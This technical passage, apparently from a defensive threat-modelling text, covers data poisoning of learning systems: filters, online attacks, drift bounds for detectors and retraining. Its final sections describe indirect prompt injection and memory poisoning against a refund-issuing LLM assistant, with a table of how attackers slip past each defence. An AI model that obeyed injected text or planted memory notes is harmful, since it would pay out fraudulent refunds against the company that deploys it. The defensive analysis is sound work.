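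Filtering removes suspicious data before training, so fewer of the attacker's records reach the model. Jagielski and colleagues propose a filter for regression called TRIM. TRIM fits a model to a random selection of n records, keeps the n records that the model predicts best, refits the model, and repeats until the loss stops changing. In most of their tests, the resulting error was within 1% of the unpoisoned model's.

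TRIM needs p, the number of attack records, as an input, and a real owner wouldn't know it. If the owner's guess is too low, some poison stays in, and if it is too high, the filter discards honest but unusual records. TRIM also filters out records that fit the model badly, so it could miss the fraud attacker's payments in a rare combination, which could fit well because so few honest payments contradict them.

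Filters for language models face a similar problem. Hu and colleagues point out that when a small amount of poison is enough, a filter has to catch nearly all of it. If an attack takes 250 documents and a filter catches 90%, the attacker needs to get 2,500 past the earlier steps. That is ten times the work, which may or may not stop the attack. Graf and colleagues tested standard filters, which passed 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with natural ones, so they hardly distinguished between the two. Some developers publish their filters, and an attacker can test its text on them in advance. The modeller should record this as part of what the attacker knows. Since nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run.

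A label delay is the time between an event and the owner's decision about how to label it. Suppose customers file only half of their disputes within a week. If the payment company labels every payment after one week, it will mark 200 of the category's 400 fraudulent payments as legitimate. The attacker did not cause these wrong labels but benefits from them, because adding its 2,000 payments now lowers the fraud rate in the training data to 2% instead of 4%.

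Waiting 60 days would correct most of the labels and give the company time to find linked accounts before their payments reach the model. The attacker would also have to wait two months to see the effect of its payments. But the model would have no training data from the last 60 days, so a new kind of fraud could succeed for longer before the model learned to decline it. A patient attacker could also keep its accounts clean until the 60 days had passed. Because disputes are evidence of fraud, the company could use recent ones at once and wait only before labeling a payment legitimate. The model would then learn about new fraud sooner, but an attacker who files false disputes would also affect it sooner.

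## When the system learns from or reads live inputs

If the payment company waits 60 days before it trains on a payment, the fraud attacker can test about six ideas a year. If the company switched to online learning, the attacker could see the effect of one payment before choosing the next. A profile of the attacker might then be wrong within two days, because the attacker would have learned something, the model would have changed, and the company might have closed some of the accounts the attacker uses.

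### A profile with a date on it

The modeller can allow for this by attaching a time t to each part of the profile, so that (K, O, I) becomes (K_t, O_t, I_t). The attacker and the system then go round a loop:

1. The attacker chooses an input a_t, using what it knows (K_t) and staying within what it can change (I_t).
2. The system learns from the input: θ_{t+1} = f(θ_t, a_t), where f is the update rule.
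3. The attacker sees some result through O_t, such as an approval.
4. The attacker adds the result to K_{t+1} and discards whatever the update has made out of date. Any money or accounts it has lost come off I_{t+1}.

Matching attacks to a profile in rounds only ever added items to it. This loop can also remove them.

Suppose the company treats every approved payment as legitimate until someone disputes it, and updates the model at once. The attacker tries a rarely used combination of gift card and delivery address, with one payment from each account per day:

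| Day | Knows at the start | Sees during the day | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | That few customers use the combination | 60 of 100 payments approved | 100 accounts with 2,000 payments left this week |
| Tuesday | That about 60% get through | 80 of 100 approved | 100 accounts with 1,900 payments left |
| Wednesday | That its own payments have probably helped | Decisions on 90 accounts | 90 accounts with 1,620 payments left, because the company has closed 10 |

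Nobody can write a new profile for every payment. It seems enough to record the starting profile, how each part changes, and the most the attacker could gain before the company noticed.

### Does the attacker need to see the future?

Early experiments on online poisoning often gave the attacker the whole stream of data in advance. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) attacked a linear classifier that updated after each of 400 examples. Their attacker knew every example, their order and the learning rate, and could alter a limited number of examples. On three of four datasets, this attacker did a lot of damage, and more than one who ignored the order. It was much less effective on the fourth, a synthetic dataset with only two features.

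The order matters because examples at some positions in the stream affect the model more than others. If the learning rate falls quickly, the first examples shape the model most, and the attacks concentrated there. If the rate was constant or fell slowly, an attacker who cared only about the final model mostly altered examples near the end. Wang and Chaudhuri suggested using the average of many recent versions of the model, so that no version depends heavily on a few examples, but they did not test this.

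A real attacker usually sees only past data. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) studies an attacker that knows the update rule, the current model and all the data so far, but no future data. At each step, the attacker estimates what future data will look like, plans a series of changes, makes only the first one, then looks at the new model and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control. The attacker tries to minimize a total that combines how far the model is from the one it wants with how much it has altered the data.

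In a small test with 500 steps, the objective that the attacker tries to minimise was 3,643 without any attack. An attacker who minimised it only for the current step reached 3,372. One who planned ahead reached 1,265, and one who knew the whole stream reached 1,256, so knowing the future barely helped here. The attacker who planned ahead altered the data heavily at first, which added a lot to the objective, and then needed only small changes to hold the model in place.

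On ten real datasets, the planner matched the attacker with full knowledge on the seven where it planned 80 steps ahead. It did worse on the other three, where the researchers limited it to 20 steps to save computing time.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on what the attacker loses by having to estimate the data, which is

loss ≤ γ · C · ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε measures the error in the estimate, C is the highest possible cost of one step, and γ is how much the attacker values the next step relative to this one. The experiments used γ = 0.99. The total cost can't exceed C / (1 − γ) in any case, so with that γ the limit is informative only if ε is below about 0.01. The experiments are better evidence than the proof that the attacker can manage without the future.

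Their attacker could alter every incoming example and read the model's parameters after each update. The fraud attacker supplies 0.2% of the payments and sees only the model's decisions, so it probably couldn't plan its attack nearly as well.

### When filters held

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) compares two attackers on systems that filter each example before learning from it. One knows the whole stream, can insert examples anywhere and wants to control the final model. The other knows only the past examples, can insert new ones only at set positions and wants the model to make errors throughout the stream. Because the attackers also differ in their goals and in where they can insert examples, the comparison doesn't isolate the value of knowing the future.

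The weakest filter rejected only examples with very large values. The strongest, called Slab, drew a line between the centres of the two classes and rejected any example that lay too far from its class's centre along that line. Against the attacker who knew the whole stream, Slab often prevented any progress towards the attacker's model while still accepting 70% to 80% of honest examples. The researchers calculated the centres from clean data that the attacker could not change. A company that kept updating the centres from live data would lose that protection.

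The result against the attacker who saw only the past depended on how hard the task was. Wang and colleagues give two extreme cases, both with one hostile example for every ten honest ones and only the weakest filter. In the first, the input is a single number, 1 or −1, and the label is its sign. The model can learn the whole task from any one honest example, so the attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of honest examples. In the second, there are 10,000 features, and the model learns about only one of them from each honest example. The attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million honest examples.

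Tests on real data, in which the attacker supplied 10% of the stream, followed the same pattern. Defences worked well on breast cancer records with nine features. On film reviews with 100 features, an attacker facing a weak filter could cause more errors than the number of examples it inserted. Setting the filter to accept 70% or 90% of honest data usually gave the fewest errors, because a stricter filter also stopped the model from learning. All these results are for linear classifiers.

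### How far can an average drift?

For a very simple learner, we can calculate how far an attacker can push it. Suppose a detector keeps a running average c and accepts any new point within a distance r of it. Each accepted point x moves the average a little:

c_{t+1} = c_t + (x_t − c_t) / n,

where a larger n gives the detector a longer memory. The attacker wants to accept a harmful point that currently lies outside the range, so it tries to drag the average towards that point. The most it can do with one input is to place it exactly r ahead of the current average.

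Let the average start at zero and let d be how far it has drifted. A share ν of the points is hostile, and each of those moves the average forward by r/n. The remaining share, 1 − ν, is normal and averages zero, so each normal point pulls the average back by d/n on average. The expected change per point is therefore

( ν·r − (1 − ν)·d ) / n.

The drift stops growing when this equals zero, which gives

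d = r·ν / (1 − ν).

In expectation, the average drifts by at most about 0.002r if 0.2% of the points are hostile, and by at most 0.25r if 20% are. A longer memory n slows the attacker down but doesn't change these limits.

This agrees with the analysis by Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. They calculate the expected drift after i points, measured in units of r, as

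( 1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i ) · ν / (1 − ν).

The first bracket rises from 0 towards 1 as i grows, leaving the same limit. The result depends on several assumptions:

- The attacker can add points but can't change or delete anyone else's, and its share stays at ν.
- The distance r stays the same, and the detector learns only from hostile points that lie within r of the current average.
- Normal points are independent and keep averaging zero. If customers' habits change, the average will move with them, and the attacker could push it further in the same direction.
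- The detector accepts every normal point, however far the average has moved.

Kloft and Laskov call the last assumption artificial. As the average drifts, the detector may start to reject honest points, and then fewer of them pull it back. They therefore add a rule that restores an earlier, safe average and pauses learning if the detector rejects more than a share α of normal points. The limit on the drift becomes

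r · ( ν + α(1 − ν) ) / ( (1 − ν)(1 − α) ).

With ν = 0.2% and α = 0.5%, this is about 0.007r. That is more than three times the first limit, but still small.

If the attacker supplies every point, each point moves the average by r/n, and there is no limit to how far the average can move. Moving it by 5r takes 5n points. If the detector never discarded data, the same shift would take about 147n points, but the detector would also be very slow to follow legitimate changes in the data.

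The payment company has both kinds of average. The fraud attacker makes all the payments on its own accounts, so ν is 1 there, and it can raise an account's average payment to $200. An average over many customers is harder to move. Suppose the company flags gift-card payments more than $40 from a running average, which is now $50. The attacker wants to make payments of $95, which is $5 over the current limit of $90, so it must raise the average by $5. With r = $40, that is a drift of 0.125r. Solving the formula for ν gives 0.125 / 1.125, so the attacker must make about 11% of the payments in the category.

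With 20% of payments, the attacker could eventually move the average by $10. If n is 10,000, the expected drift reaches $5 after about 8,700 payments. Roughly 1,700 of these are the attacker's and would cost it about $160,000, although it would receive gift cards in return. This limit doesn't apply to the fraud model because the model is much more complicated than an average.

Kloft and Laskov tested their formula on recorded web traffic and 20 kinds of attack on web servers. The attacks lay 0.058r to 0.179r outside the accepted range, so the formula predicts that an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. They then simulated one of the attacks, for which the formula predicted 15.2%. The attack failed when the attacker had 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. This closely matches the prediction, but they simulated only one attack, and the attacker knew the current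 average at every step.

### Newer work on attackers who adapt

Research in 2025 and 2026 has looked for similar limits on more complex systems. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) distinguishes a static attacker, who corrupts data at the start, from a dynamic one, who watches the learner and chooses each corrupted point in response. It offers certificates, which are proofs that bound the harm from any dynamic attacker who chooses points from a fixed set. The modeller has to specify that set, so a mistake in the influence entry could make the certificate useless.

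Other work deals with continual learning, in which a model learns tasks one after another. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) describes the attacker by how many tasks it can poison, how much it can change in each, and whether its changes include a consistent shift. The paper proposes a defence that checks tasks against one another, and proves that the learner still converges if the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total.

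For example, if an attacker poisons 100 of the first 10,000 tasks and 1,000 of the first million, its share falls from 1% to 0.1%. This fits the drift formula, where d shrinks to zero as ν does. An attacker with 2,000 payments every week keeps a constant share if traffic is constant, so a guarantee of this kind wouldn't cover it.

An attacker may need access to the data for only one task. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) studies such an attacker, who has no access to the trained model. Most standard defences assume that only a small part of the training data is poisoned, and the paper describes them as unsuitable for continual learning. This may be because a small share of all the data can be a large share of one task's data, as in the gift-card category.

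By contrast, the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes continual learners as more resistant to traditional poisoning, because they don't train on a fixed dataset. It lists gradual poisoning over many updates as a subject for future research. Both views could be right, since an attack designed for a fixed dataset may fail on a changing model while one designed for the updates succeeds.

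### Retraining can also protect a model

An attacker's knowledge of a model goes out of date when the model is updated. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) measured this in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* by retraining three kinds of intrusion detector every day for three days. They gave the attacker full access to the detector on the first day and used its parameters from that day to prepare evasion attacks against all three days' versions.

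On the first day, the attacks greatly reduced the accuracy of all three detectors. One round of retraining brought every detector back above 90% accuracy against attacks based on the old parameters, and a second round kept it there. The new training data contained no attack examples, so the detectors hadn't learned to recognise the attacks. Retraining had apparently moved the boundary between harmless and malicious traffic enough to make those attacks much less effective.

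The result comes from a draft and covers one dataset over three days. The dataset contains several staged scenarios, so the traffic may have changed more from day to day than on an ordinary network. The attacker also edited feature lists directly and didn't try to adapt to the new model. The most important limitation is that the attacker couldn't add anything to the retraining data. If the payment company retrained more often, the attacker's knowledge would go out of date sooner, but the attacker's payments would also reach the model sooner.

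If the company retrained daily instead of weekly, the attacker would get about 286 answers from each version of the model instead of 2,000. But if each version learned from a full year of payments, one new day would hardly change it, and the attacker could combine answers from many versions. Training on a shorter period of payments makes the attacker's knowledge outdated sooner, but it also gives each of the attacker's payments more weight. The company could test both effects on stored data, first by using last week's copy of the model to design attacks on today's, and then by adding hostile payments to the training set.

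### When outside text acts as an instruction

A system can be open to a similar loop even if its parameters never change. Suppose the payment company introduces an assistant, built on a language model, that reads customers' messages about disputes, looks at merchants' websites and can issue refunds. Its output depends on everything it reads:

y = h_θ(s, u, e, m),

where s is the company's instructions, u is the request from the employee using it, e is outside text and m is stored memory. The model receives all four as one long series of tokens. The company can mark where the outside text begins, but the model may still act on a sentence in e as if the company or the employee had written it. This is what makes indirect prompt injection possible.

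An attacker who writes a dispute message controls only e. It must know or guess that an assistant will read the message and can issue refunds. It can see whether a refund arrives and reword its next message if one doesn't. By buying the assistant, the company made indirect prompt injection available to the fraud attacker, even though the attacker's own abilities haven't changed.

*Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* (Radanliev, Santos and Maple, 2026) treats an agent's security as a property of how it interacts with its surroundings over time, rather than of the model alone. The paper argues that an error in what an agent perceives can spread to its plans and then to its actions, and that no single defence protects all of these stages. That fits the refund example, but the paper's experiments used two long-established attacks on image classifiers.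 It presents the part about agents as a framework for research and doesn't measure how often attacks on agents work.

Google and Check Point Research counted attempted prompt injections, and those counts don't measure how likely an assistant is to obey one. *JevBreak* measured attack success, but on models that only pick an answer from a list, whereas an assistant may have to carry out several steps before the attacker gains anything.

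A success rate also depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. If each message independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 messages works would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real tries are rarely independent, though. In the backdoor experiments by Hu and colleagues, the rare trigger succeeded 1.8% of the time on a single try. If tries were independent, the chance of at least one success in 32 would have been about 44%, but the actual figure was 10.5%, presumably because some prompts were much more vulnerable than others. An attacker who can see which messages work would stop using tries on the rest, and a test with a fixed set of messages can't measure how much this helps.

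### Stored memory

Some assistants save notes for later use. The memory then changes as the assistant works:

m_{t+1} = g(m_t, e_t, y_t),

where g is the rule for what to save. This has the same form as the update in online learning, with memory in place of the parameters. The assistant might read a hostile message and save a note that refunds involving a certain merchant need no checks. It would then read the note in later cases, long after the message itself has gone.

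Without memory, a hostile message affects only the case in which the assistant reads it. If the assistant handles 200 disputes a day, consults the note in all of them and keeps it for 30 days, one successful message could influence 6,000 cases. The entry for the attacker's influence should therefore include how long the attacker's text lasts and which other customers' cases it can reach. Keeping a separate memory for each customer would confine the note to the attacker's own disputes.

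Unlike a running average, memory has no general limit on drift. Thousands of accurate notes may not offset a false one, because the assistant may follow the one note that fits the case. In this respect, a false note resembles a backdoor with a rare trigger.

### Which part each defence narrows

| Defence | Part of the profile | What the attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Let the assistant read only approved sources | Influence: fewer places to write | Write in an approved source, such as a dispute message |
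| Filter outside text for instructions | Influence: less of its text gets through | Reword the text until it passes |
| Mark outside text and train the model not to obey it | Influence over the model's actions, but not over the text | Look for wording that the model still obeys |
| Keep the company's instructions and list of tools secret | Knowledge | Guess them, or work them out from replies |
| Stop the assistant from sending data to outside addresses | Observation | Cause harm that needs no reply, such as a refund |
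| Limit the number of messages from each person | Influence and observation: fewer tries and fewer answers | Use more accounts |
| Have an employee approve refunds above $100 | Influence over the outcome | Ask for many refunds of $99 |
| Save notes only after an employee approves them | Influence over later cases | Attack one case at a time, or mislead the employee |

The first three defences reduce the chance that hostile text changes what the assistant does. The $100 rule works even if they fail, because it doesn't rely on the model or a filter to recognise an attack. The company can also calculate the most that an assistant under an attacker's control could pay out. With a further limit of 20 unapproved refunds a day, that would be $2,000 a day. The company has no such figure for a filter, whose failure rate may rise once attackers have studied it.

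Multiplying the failure rates of several defences can underestimate how many attacks will succeed. If a filter stops 90% of hostile messages and the model ignores 90% of them, 1% should succeed, assuming the two defences fail independently. But the messages that get past the filter may also be the ones the model is most likely to obey, especially if the attacker has tested them against both. The company should test the defences together, with a tester who knows how they work and can revise each message after seeing the result.

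The company can also keep dated copies of the assistant's memory and restore an earlier one after an attack, similar to the safe state that Kloft and Laskov use for their detector. To choose the right copy, it has to know when the first hostile note entered the memory, so it needs to record the text each note came from. Restoring the memory doesn't reverse refunds the assistant has already paid.
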